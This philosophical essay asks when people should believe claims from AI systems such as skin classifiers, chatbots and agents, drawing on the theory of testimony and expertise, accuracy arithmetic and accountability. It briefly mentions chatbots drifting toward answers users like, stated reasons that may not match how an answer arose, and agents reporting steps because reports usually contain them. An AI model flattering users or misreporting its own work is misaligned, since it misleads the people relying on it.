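# Trusting AI testimony: when to accept claims from systems without credentials that may outperform experts

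## Testimony, experts and the systems in question

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean a claim that one party offers and another may believe on that party's word, such as directions from a passer-by. The philosophy of testimony asks when a hearer ought to believe such claims, and philosophers developed it with human sources in mind. Computer programs now make claims of the same outward form about diagnoses, proofs and everyday facts. Some of these programs hold no professional licence but do better than trained experts on the cases where the two have been compared.

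Suppose a dermatologist examines a dark mole on a patient's back and tells her it is harmless, but a program that classifies photographs of skin gives it a high probability of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The patient cannot judge the mole herself, and nothing she could learn in a week about dermatology or software would settle the matter, but she still has to decide whether to go home or ask for a biopsy. A chatbot can be right where many doctors have failed. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, recount the story of a child who had seen 17 doctors for chronic pain and got an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. The story doesn't show how often this happens, since parents whom a chatbot misled seldom make the news.

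### Why most knowledge rests on others' word

The patient's position is ordinary. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his stalling car needs carburetor work, that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular type. He could look into any one of these but not all of them, and for some beliefs, such as those about relativity physics, he doubts he has the mathematical ability to follow the evidence.

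Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational if the hearer has good reasons to believe that the source has good reasons to believe the claim. The hearer's reasons concern the source and don't strengthen the case for the claim itself, which rests on whatever evidence the source has. He considers them sufficient even when the hearer has not done the relevant inquiry, could never become competent to do it, cannot assess the evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. He argues that anyone who denies this must accept that people's beliefs become less rational as their culture's knowledge grows.

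Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years making equipment and improving the accelerator, and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups then made measurements on 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

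Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer to experts and must sometimes refuse to think for herself. He offers less guidance to the patient with the mole, because he grants that when experts disagree and she cannot rank them, she must suspend belief or settle the question on some nonrational basis. He insists only that she should not make her own diagnosis.

Another difficulty in her case is whether the program counts as an expert. Hardwig ties expertise to sustained and systematic inquiry, and it is unclear whether a skin classifier has inquired into anything. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, ties expertise to truth. His expert has a substantial stock of true beliefs in a field, more than the vast majority of people have, and the skill to reach true answers to new questions. A program with high accuracy on new cases comes close to meeting this definition, if we read "beliefs"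 loosely, but may still not meet Hardwig's.

### Reductionism and non-reductionism

Philosophers mostly agree that people learn a great deal from testimony. They disagree about the "how" and the "when" (Gelfert, 2018, *Testimony*).

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent evidence that the source is reliable. David Hume gives the classic statement of this view in "Of Miracles", a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*. He writes that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. A hundred observations against fifty support only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one support a fairly strong one. Hume applies the same rule to testimony. He says people believe witnesses because they have found by experience that reports usually match the facts, and that reports do so because people have tolerable memories, are inclined to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a falsehood.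 Because these findings are about human beings, a follower of Hume cannot apply them to an unfamiliar program and has to start collecting observations again.

Modern reductionists disagree about how much the hearer's evidence must cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes a global version, which requires reasons to think testimony in general is reliable, from a local one, which requires reasons to think this source is reliable on this occasion. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading reductionist, objects to the global version on the grounds that testimony is too mixed to have one level of reliability. For example, your friends are probably excellent sources on what music they like but worse ones on politics. She also warns of gullibility. If hearers didn't need positive reasons, a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger on an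 arbitrary website simply because nothing had yet aroused suspicion.

Non-reductionists reply that hearers may believe what they are told by default, unless they have reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought nature had equipped people for this with two matching principles. The first is a propensity to speak the truth, so strong that he wrote in 1764 of even the greatest liars that "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times" (quoted in Diller 2010, *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*). The second is a disposition to believe what others say, which is unlimited in children until they encounter deceit.

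The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises two further objections to global reductionism from the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. First, checking whether Alice tells the truth may mean asking Bill, and checking Bill may mean asking Carly, so the checking either goes in a circle or never ends. Second, nobody has time to confirm enough reports about history, medicine and biology first-hand to show that such reports are generally true. Local reductionists avoid most of this, since a long acquaintance with one friend may be enough to justify trusting that friend. They have more trouble with small children, who know too little to vet their parents, and with the traveller who asks a stranger for directions to her hotel and seems justified in believing the answer.

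Jennifer Lackey's test case for a source the hearer knows nothing about is a notebook dropped by aliens. It is written in what looks like English and reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no reason to believe or doubt it, and many philosophers think believing it would be irrational. A wholly unfamiliar AI system is closer to the notebook than to the traveller's stranger, who is at least a person. A reductionist will withhold belief until she has evidence about the system. A non-reductionist's answer depends on why she thinks we may accept testimony by default. If she agrees with Reid that people are naturally truthful, her reason does not extend to software. Tyler Burge's version, which Goldman quotes, is broader. It allows a person to accept anything intelligible that is "presented as true" unless there are stronger reasons against doing so. That wording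 could cover a program if programs can present something as true, which is disputed.

For the patient with the mole, though, it hardly matters which school is right. Goldman points out that default principles don't help when two sources contradict each other, because nobody can be entitled, all things considered, to believe both. The patient therefore needs to find out something about both the dermatologist and the program.

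### Three kinds of system, and how developers test them

What she can find out depends on the type of program. The skin classifier is a narrow predictor, meaning it takes only photographs and returns a number in answer to one fixed question. It gives no reasons and cannot answer follow-up questions.

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, takes nearly any question in ordinary language and answers the same way. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, reports that he changed his views on affirmative action after a conversation with ChatGPT about immigration. Robin Hill, a computer scientist writing in Communications of the ACM, suggests that a chatbot's answer at least conveys what a lot of people say on a topic. She adds that the answer's usefulness depends on how coherent and diverse those people are, and that hand-coding or restricted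 input may dilute it.

An agent usually uses the same kind of language model, but it carries out a series of steps before it reports. It might search a patient's records, run a calculation, look up recent trials and then write a summary with a recommendation. The hearer has to judge both the claims about the patient and the claims about which records and trials the agent consulted.

All three are trained. Developers give the program many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit those examples. The skin classifier's examples are photographs labeled with the right answer. A chatbot first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and later stages reward answers that human raters or automatic checks approve. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, and developers often cannot explain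 why a program gave a particular output.

A good fit to the training examples proves little, because a program can achieve it by memorising them. Developers therefore score the program on held-out test data, which are cases it did not see in training. If the test cases leak into the training data, the score comes out too high. Scoring also requires a reference standard, the answer that the testers treat as correct. For moles, that answer would usually come from a laboratory examination of the removed tissue.

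A single accuracy figure can mislead. If 5% of moles are melanomas, a program that labels every mole harmless is right 95% of the time but useless, because it misses every melanoma. Testers therefore report both sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the program flags, and specificity, the share of harmless moles that it clears.

The patient wants to know how likely the program is to be right about her, which neither sensitivity nor specificity measures. If the program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and 50 of 1,000 moles are melanomas, it flags 45 of the melanomas and 190 of the 950 harmless moles. Only 45 of its 235 alarms, or 19%, are correct, while more than 99% of its all-clears are right. At a specialist clinic where half the moles are melanomas, the same program raises 450 correct alarms and 100 false ones per 1,000 moles, so 82% of its alarms are correct. Its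 alarm therefore deserves far more belief at the clinic. Testers can measure the dermatologist's sensitivity and specificity on the same moles, and the same arithmetic applies.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Few patients have such figures for either party. Goldman asks whether a novice can reasonably judge one of two rival experts more credible without becoming an expert. Socrates raises the problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where he wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman answers with a cautious yes and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert offers, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track record. All five are harder to obtain or interpret when one side is an AI system.

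Even when the experts are human, a novice has trouble using their arguments, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether they are true. If one expert in a debate rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is still some sign that the first knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a weaker sign, since a coached witness can produce them. Unlike a skin classifier, a chatbot gives the patient plenty of arguments, but its replies are quick and smooth whether or not they are right. On request it will write an equally polished case for the opposite diagnosis. The reasons it gives also may not be the ones that produced its answer.

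Agreement looks more promising: why not ask more sources and count? Goldman shows with a little probability theory why counting can fail. The weight of a piece of testimony is its likelihood ratio, the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. For two sources X and Y who both assert a claim H, the combined ratio is a product:

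[P(X asserts H | H) / P(X asserts H | not-H)] × [P(Y asserts H | X does, and H) / P(Y asserts H | X does, and not-H)]

The second bracket is what Y adds. If Y blindly follows X, both of its probabilities are 1, the bracket equals 1, and Y adds nothing. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, so long as Y is as likely to follow when X is wrong as when X is right. Suppose X asserts H 80% of the time when H is true and 20% of the time when H is false. The ratio is 4, which moves a hearer from even odds to 80%. A second source that is equally good and independent raises the ratio to 16 and her confidence to 94%, while one that only follows X leaves her confidence at 80%.

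In *When experts disagree*, David Coady replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even if he is right, a hearer has reason to be wary when AI systems agree. Two runs of one chatbot resemble Goldman's leader and follower, and chatbots from different companies have learned from overlapping text and may share its mistakes. Human experts influence one another too, as Goldman stresses, but a patient can at least seek a second opinion from a doctor at another hospital, while she has no comparable way to find an AI system trained on separate text.

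Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because certifiers attest that a trainee has mastered the field's methods and basic facts as they see them. The skin classifier has not been through a medical residency or board certification, and passing a human exam may not imply the same things about a chatbot as about a graduate.

Interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A program has no financial interest in its answers, but the company that sells it has a large one and may also run the tests and publish the results. Less visibly, training on users' ratings can push a chatbot towards answers that users like. Goldman worries most about a bias that runs through a whole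 discipline, because the novice cannot detect it by consulting more of its members. A classifier trained on dermatologists' labels could inherit such a bias, and the novice's dermatologist would be no more likely to notice it than she would.

That leaves track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that she can score past answers even in a field where she has no opinions of her own, because a claim that is beyond her today can be obvious later. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. A source that repeatedly gets such things right beforehand must have some special way of knowing. A biopsy similarly allows a claim about the mole to be checked, although the patient then relies on the pathologist's word.

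Goldman admits that novices can seldom obtain these records; a juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. Records are easier to compile for AI systems than for doctors, since researchers can test a classifier on ten thousand old photographs in an afternoon. The results are harder to interpret. The company may have replaced the version that was tested, or the test photographs may show skin unlike the patient's. A chatbot's record on one kind of question may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and an agent's investigations vary so much that few of them repeat. Goldman also extends trust from proven experts to the people they train, because teachers pass on their knowledge and methods. Extending it in the same way to a new model from the same company would be rash, because the new model could be better overall but worse at classifying moles.

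## Is an AI system's output testimony?

Goldman's five kinds of evidence all bear on whether a source is likely to be right, and the patient with the mole can gather them for a program without deciding what kind of thing it is. Many philosophers would deny, however, that the program has told her anything, because the usual view is that only persons give testimony. On that view, a chatbot's verdict on her mole would be like a fuel gauge reading. The distinction matters most to non-reductionists, because their permission to believe by default covers testimony and may not cover gauge readings.

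### The case against

Freiman finds three assumptions behind the usual view. A testifier must intend to deliver the testimony. It must be open to normative assessment, meaning that others can judge whether it was rational and responsible in making the claim. It must also be the kind of thing that people can trust. If all three are necessary and a chatbot fails one, its outputs are not testimony.

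Freiman assembled the list from the work of philosophers, few of whom are committed to all of it. The demand for assessment leads to arguments about responsibility. For example, Sparrow et al. (2025) claim in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine that cannot answer for its actions cannot answer for its assertions either. Intention and trust raise different problems.

### Intention and assertion

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) points out that someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has not asserted it, even if a listener learns the fact from hearing it. Cases like this suggest that testimony requires intention, but Jennifer Lackey's definition is looser. A speaker testifies that p by an act of communication if, partly because of the act's content, either the speaker reasonably intends to convey p or someone reasonably takes the act to convey p.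 Under the second condition, Sylvia Plath's diaries can count as testimony, though they were published after her death and she may never have meant to tell readers some of what they learn from them.

A chatbot's answer seems to qualify in the same way, since the patient can reasonably take it to convey that her mole is harmless. Lackey's definition alone would not exclude it, but she excludes devices on the further ground that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires, goals and motives. Plath's diaries don't show that intention is unnecessary, though, because she meant to write those sentences even if she addressed them to nobody.

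Graham (2022) objects in *Testimony is not disjunctive* that Lackey has forced several concepts into one, when the word "testimony" has more than one meaning. If he is right, someone who says that chatbots testify and someone who denies it may not be disagreeing.

Elizabeth Fricker has a stricter view of testimony than Lackey's definition suggests. She calls automated train announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a live person making statements, but nobody is. Yet she grants that a passenger who discovers this still has her basis for believing what she hears. This is a large concession because it means the passenger can rely on the announcements even though they aren't testimony.

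Lackey (2008) argues in *Learning from Words* that people can gain knowledge from a source that doesn't believe what it says, and so doesn't have that knowledge itself. Her example is a creationist schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but thinks she ought to teach what the scientific evidence supports. The teacher tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they seem to come away knowing it. Lackey concludes that people learn from one another's words and not, strictly speaking, from one another's beliefs.

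The teacher example supports the case for chatbots less than it may seem to, because the teacher has thought about what her pupils should hear, she answers for her lessons, and the scientists whose work she passes on do believe it. Another of Lackey's characters, Bertha, is closer to a chatbot. A brain injury makes her take deer for horses, yet her statements about the animals are reliable, and not because of anyone's good judgement. If she can still give her hearers knowledge, it becomes hard to say why a well-tested machine could not, except that she is a person. In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio asks whether AI systems can give users knowledge that the systems themselves don't have.

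Recent work mostly approaches intention through assertion, since many philosophers think that to testify is to assert something. Williams and Bayne see a serious case that chatbots make assertions. Developers fine-tune chatbots to produce true answers, and users rely on them for that. Chatbots also explain their statements, defend them when challenged and withdraw them when refuted. There is also some evidence that chatbots have belief-like states. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of internal activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Changing this activity made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Other researchers found internal states that set a model to a task, such as translating a text. Setting a task is part of what an intention does, but none of these findings comes very close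 to an intention to inform somebody.

In *AI assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that an asserter must also be open to sanction by its hearers. They must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to its reputation, in a sense, but nobody would say it makes assertions, because it has no interests that a bad reputation could damage. They think the same is true of current chatbots.

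Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters". They compare a chatbot to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but not all of them. The self-cleaning thermometer is a difficulty for this view because it also meets some of the conditions for assertion, though it can't defend or explain a reading as a chatbot can.

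Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that chatbots can't pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertion does, because they can't show a moral attitude he calls discursive respect. In a good conversation, each speaker shows it by giving proper weight to what the other wants to find out and acting on it. He argues that whoever receives this respect in a joint undertaking owes it back, since otherwise they would be free riding. But nobody owes it to a chatbot, he maintains, so the chatbot can't be showing it. Opponents reply that an airport announcement gives passengers the same knowledge whether an employee or a computer makes it, so the attitudes behind it may not matter. Almotahari answers that the computer would be passing on knowledge in some other way, perhaps as a reliable clock does.

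In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models understand what asserting something requires of a speaker. They used Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true together, but asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it. The team built such sentences from 200 propositions and asked 12 models whether a speaker, Robin, made sense in saying them. Nearly all the models judged the sentences as people do, as making less sense than ordinary statements but more than flat contradictions. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off, so the models had done more than memorise that the wording is odd.

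The team then compared what each model would say in a given state of evidence and belief with what it inferred about a speaker who said the same thing. The two often didn't match, and the models' written reasoning tended to apply a remembered rule about the paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement that speakers must meet. This is some evidence that a system can know a lot about assertion without working the way speakers do. The experiment can't settle whether a chatbot's own answers are assertions, because it used set scenarios about what a speaker could say.

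### Trust and reliance

The argument from trust starts with Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between people, who can betray our trust or let us down, and things we merely rely on, which can only disappoint us. Karen Jones adds that trust is not an attitude anyone can adopt towards machinery. The patient has a grievance against the dermatologist if he clears the mole after barely glancing at it, but if the skin classifier gets it wrong, she has been unlucky with a tool, and any grievance is against the people who built or chose it. Gloria Origgi similarly says that a person who trusts a bridge really trusts the people who built and maintain it.

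So far this concerns what the patient may feel, and it is not obvious that her beliefs should depend on it. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues that they can. A speaker who tells a listener something invites her trust, and as soon as she understands this, she has a reason to believe him that doesn't come from evidence. Richard Moran, whom Goldberg quotes, similarly speaks of the speaker's "guarantee" that the claim is true. If they are right, good human testimony gives the listener a kind of reason for belief that accuracy figures can't provide.

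It is doubtful how much a speaker's invitation to trust adds. A sincere guarantee from someone who is wrong half the time gives little support to a hearer who knows this, and Hinchman himself accepts that other considerations can defeat the reason the invitation provides. A hearer with excellent evidence that a source is accurate seems not to need a guarantee. The invitation could make a real difference only when she knows little about whether the source is accurate.

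Some philosophers would instead loosen the notion of trust. In her abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Annalisa Coliva argues that accounts of trust modelled on relations between people cannot easily explain how trust in AI is possible, and that they often confuse trust with trustworthiness. She proposes "hinge trust", a notion inspired by Wittgenstein.

### Instruments, informants and stand-ins

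If a chatbot's output isn't testimony, philosophers need another account of the beliefs people form from it. The obvious candidate is Sanford Goldberg's notion of instrument-based belief, a belief formed by relying on an instrument's reading. For example, a driver looks at the fuel gauge and forms a belief about how much fuel is in the tank. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that such accounts examine the causal chain behind the reading and the user's ability to see it, but neglect content in natural language.

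The objection is stronger for chatbots than for skin classifiers, which output a single number, much like a gauge. A chatbot's reliability varies with the question, so the hearer has to consider what a sentence claims before deciding how far to rely on it. To address this, Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief, in which the source is non-human, as with an instrument, but the content comes in sentences, as with testimony.

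He later added the narrower concept of AI-testimony, which has three conditions:

1. The output states a proposition, or lets the hearer infer one.
2. An AI system generates it and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved.
3. The hearer experiences it much as she would experience testimony from a person.

A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction fails the second condition, and so does a phone that reads out a text message from one's brother. As a definition of how someone gains knowledge, however, the account is too broad. Freiman adds only that the proposition must be true, not that the system must be reliable, so a chatbot that guessed the patient's diagnosis correctly would have given her knowledge. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, raises a different objection, that AI systems can simply give testimony and Freiman's in-between category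 is unnecessary.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks the definition also leaves out too much. Suppose a student has several chatbots write an essay on the Soviet collapse, picks one version and hands it in. Her professor recognizes the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. Because the student selected the text, it may not count as AI-testimony, although the case seems worth studying. More broadly, Bell objects that a new label doesn't help anyone decide when to believe the output.

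His alternative is to treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, and see which conclusions about human testimony also apply to it. He takes his rules from Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. The human and the AI system must share observable features, and in the human case those features must cause or otherwise account for the property of interest. There must also be no known difference that would stop them from doing so in the AI case. For example, a good track record makes one human expert a better source than another because it indicates which of them is more likely to be right. A program's lack of beliefs doesn't interfere with that, so a good track record also makes one AI system a better source than another.

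This seems the most useful of the proposals, but it depends on identifying the differences that matter. Bell lists both track record and consensus among experts as things that carry over. He may be wrong to include consensus, given how much training text chatbots share.

Edward Craig's distinction between informants and mere sources of information does not match these labels. An informant tells us something, whereas we learn from a source by observing it. One person can be both. A dermatologist is a source when her face falls at the sight of a mole, and an informant when she tells the patient what it is. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people ordinarily treat chatbots as informants. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, but don't treat thermometers this way. He admits that this rests on introspection and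 everyday observation. Even if he is right about how people behave, they could be wrong to treat chatbots as informants.

John Greco has proposed four models of how people might learn from generative AI, treating it as an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent or part of a group agent. In his abstract for the UC Irvine conference, he suggests that different models may suit different technologies.

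### Five cases

| Case | Testimony, if only persons testify | Instrument-based belief | AI-testimony | Craig's contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer reads 39°C | No | Yes | No | Mere source |
| A recorded station announcement | No, for Fricker | Yes, on a broad reading | No | Mere source, though staff may inform through it |
| The creationist teacher | Yes | No | No | Informant |
| A chatbot reports a study | No | Yes, on a broad reading | Yes | Disputed |
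| An agent reports its own experiment | No | Yes, on a broad reading | Yes | Disputed |

The announcement about platform 4 may be AI-testimony if an AI system composed it from live data, but not if staff recorded the whole sentence. The passenger can't hear the difference, and she mainly needs to know whether the information is current, so the label is of little use to her. Bell's method works well enough here, because she can ask how often the announcement has been wrong, just as she would ask about a station employee.

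The last two cases get the same entry in every column, but the hearer can check quite different things in each. Suppose a chatbot tells the patient that a published trial found a new scan better than examination by eye. In another abstract for the conference, Edward Mark suggests treating a language model as a reporter of what some authority would say. On this view, the patient may believe the claim if the trial's researchers are authorities on such matters, they did assert it, the chatbot reliably reports what they assert, and she is justified in thinking that it does. Her belief then ultimately rests on human testimony, which the chatbot relays. She can check the chatbot's report by reading the paper.

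*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of testimony without the standing of a testifier. It predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than who said what and where. If so, a chatbot could describe medical opinion on scans correctly but attribute it to the wrong trial, or to one that never took place.

The courier model doesn't cover a case where an agent reports that it compared two classifiers on 400 photographs and that the newer one missed fewer melanomas, because no human had asserted this before. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, gives two conditions for counting a machine's statement about itself as evidence. The words must refer to something real (reference), and that thing must have produced them (causation). Šekrst applies these conditions to chatbots' statements about their own consciousness,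 and traces the standard denials to a small set of example dialogues that developers used in later training. The conditions also apply to the agent's report. The agent may have written that all 400 photographs were processed because they were, or because reports of experiments usually contain such a sentence. The patient's hospital can check by reading the computer's logs and running the comparison again, but it can't check claims about consciousness this way.

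### What depends on the label

Much of what a hearer should believe is the same whether or not an AI system's output counts as testimony. In the earlier example, where 5% of moles were melanomas, 19% of the skin classifier's alarms were right. An alarm from a dermatologist or a warning light with the same sensitivity and specificity would deserve the same 19% confidence, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the source has intentions, offers guarantees or can betray the hearer. Evidence that a source is unreliable also counts against it equally, whether it is called an informant or a gauge.

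Whether an output is labelled testimony helps a hearer decide what evidence to look for. A competent doctor may lie, so a patient has to ask about honesty and competence separately. For a classifier, she would ask how accurate it is on moles like hers and what interests the company had in publishing its accuracy figures.

Classifying an AI's output as testimony can change whether we should trust it by default, but only when evidence is thin and only for non-reductionists whose default, unlike Reid's, doesn't rest on human honesty. Suppose the patient has no figures, only an answer from a chatbot she has never used. A reductionist will tell her to withhold belief whatever the answer is called. A non-reductionist may let her accept it if it is testimony, but she probably needs more evidence if it is an instrument's read-out. Ernest Sosa, whose view Freiman discusses, holds that we may trust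 our senses without a rational basis but need one for instruments, which we build up by using them and finding them right. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that none of the main theories of testimony justifies immediate, automatic trust in language models, although a model can be a credible expert under limited conditions.

Bell's as-if testifier also gives users no right to blame the machine, because he lists the capacity to be a proper target of resentment or disappointment among the features that humans have and AI systems lack. Petruzella argues that because people treat chatbots as informants, they owe chatbots at least a fair hearing, including when a chatbot makes claims about its inner states. Almotahari reasons in the opposite direction, concluding that chatbots don't assert anything because nobody owes them the respect due to a conversational partner.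 Both accept that taking part in testimony brings obligations, but someone who only wants to know whether a mole is dangerous doesn't need to settle their dispute.

If the answer was wrong and she wants redress, she can't leave the question open. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that a chatbot can't really apologise, because a serious apology requires moral agency, though it will readily say sorry. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to fall on the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't speak at all or we need a broader notion of responsibility. Freiman would have her seek redress from the people and institutions behind the system, but he doesn't say how they should divide the responsibility, leaving that to later work.

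## Accountability and cross-examination

When the skin classifier clears a mole that turns out to be a melanoma, the patient needs somebody to answer for the mistake. In *The Testimony Gap*, Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady argue that accountability affects what she should believe in the first place, as well as her chance of redress. They think that if nobody answers for the classifier's result, it gives her no reason to believe anything about her mole.

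### The testimony gap

Their argument has five steps:

1. Asserting something is an act, and the speaker is responsible for it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output, taken alone, gives nobody a reason for belief or action.
5. It can serve as a reason only once one or more people accept responsibility for it.

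The first premise comes from Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who thinks the meaning of a claim lies in what it commits the speaker to. Someone who calls a ring pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and act accordingly. If others challenge her, she owes them reasons. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what follows from the words and so can't really mean them.

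This is plausible as a description of what speakers owe each other, but there are competing theories of meaning, and Sparrow and Flenady set aside the book in which Cappelen and Dever argue that AI outputs do have content. One of Sparrow and Flenady's examples is also out of date. They write that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured and not green, but cannot stop when a light turns red. Driverless cars do stop at red lights. The example now supports only the claim that nobody can hold the car responsible if it fails to stop, which is the second premise.

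Most writers on the ethics of AI accept the second premise. Sparrow and Flenady accept it because they think that only something that could feel remorse or suffer punishment can be responsible, and that we tell remorse from irritation by looking at faces and listening to voices. They ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this reasoning is controversial, but add that any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would support their argument equally well. A critic might object that people hold companies responsible even though companies have no faces. Sparrow and Flenady would probably reply that a company acts through people who can feel remorse. A classifier is not made up of such people, although many of them build, sell and use it.

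The fourth step is the weak one, as one of Brandom's own examples shows. He describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things. The parrot doesn't understand the words and isn't accountable for them. Brandom nevertheless allows that a person who hears the squawk may infer that something red is in front of the bird, because the squawk reliably occurs when something red is there. She could draw the same inference from a photocell. But in his view she can't take a claim from the parrot as a premise for her own reasoning, because the parrot hasn't claimed anything.

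Sparrow and Flenady liken AI outputs to these squawks. But a reliable squawk is a reason for belief, so the comparison doesn't support their conclusion that outputs are "evidentially worthless" without a human being to vouch for them. They could reply that anyone who observes a machine, decides that it tracks something and forms a belief is responsible for that belief. That is true, but it means that every careful user vouches for the outputs she believes, and the fifth step then requires only good evidence that the machine is reliable.

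Suppose one hospital has tested the skin classifier on 10,000 moles with known biopsy results, but its lawyers won't let anyone take responsibility for the verdicts. A second hospital has tested nothing, but its director publicly accepts full responsibility for every verdict. A patient should go to the first hospital if she wants to know whether her mole is dangerous, and to the second if she cares about compensation. Accepting responsibility doesn't make a verdict more likely to be true, and Sparrow and Flenady come close to granting this. They say a complete explanation of how a machine works isn't always necessary, since it may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgement has observed it to be reliable over time.

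Their argument is stronger for hearers who have no such evidence, which is most of them. The patient will never see the 10,000 results, so she has to take the accuracy figure on somebody's word. Sparrow and Flenady argue that in nearly every case where people seem to rely on a machine, they are really relying on a person who has already vouched for it. The designer or regulator who supplies the figure can exaggerate it or test the wrong moles. Someone who stands to lose a licence or a lawsuit over a false figure has a reason to get it right. Accountability therefore affects what the patient should believe, through the people who report the machine's accuracy and only to the extent that the penalties are real.

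A person can vouch for a machine's output without having checked it. Sparrow and Flenady discuss weapons software that only lists targets, which soldiers then routinely attack. A human formally makes each decision but adds no information. Sparrow and Flenady worry that in such cases we may blame people for claims they had no means of checking. They also borrow the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between a justification and an excuse. A doctor who answers a complaint with "the machine said so" has offered an excuse. To justify herself, she would have to explain why she thought the machine was reliable.

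### Reputation and follow-up questions

Reputation is a milder form of accountability than a lawsuit, and it works between strangers. It is central to TsviBT's LessWrong essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind a chatbot). TsviBT argues that when people assert things in public, others track how reliable they are on each subject, so they trust one friend about mathematics and another about emotions. Listeners can also ask the speaker for examples, definitions, and the possibilities she considered and rejected.

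Hearers can trace a claim to its origin by asking questions. In the essay's example, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their opinion from Eve, David has one witness instead of two. This is Goldman's problem of the leader and the follower, and David can solve it by asking Carol and Bob how they know. This would be harder with chatbot text, which TsviBT describes as unsourced summaries of near-consensus.

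The essay addresses people who publish such text as if they had written it. TsviBT argues that if the text contains something surprising and they haven't investigated it thoroughly, they don't know that it is right and shouldn't post it, and that if they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. Sparrow and Flenady's standard is less strict, since it lets a suitably qualified person bring an output into the conversation by vouching for it. The stricter standard seems reasonable, because a person who signs unchecked text is in the position of the second hospital's director.

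The most useful reader reply compares two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it's even and tripling it and adding one when it's odd. The other is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If an LLM turned out to have produced both, the first post would keep all its value because anyone can check the arithmetic, but the second would be worthless. So the less readers can check a claim for themselves, the more it matters that someone has staked their reputation on it.

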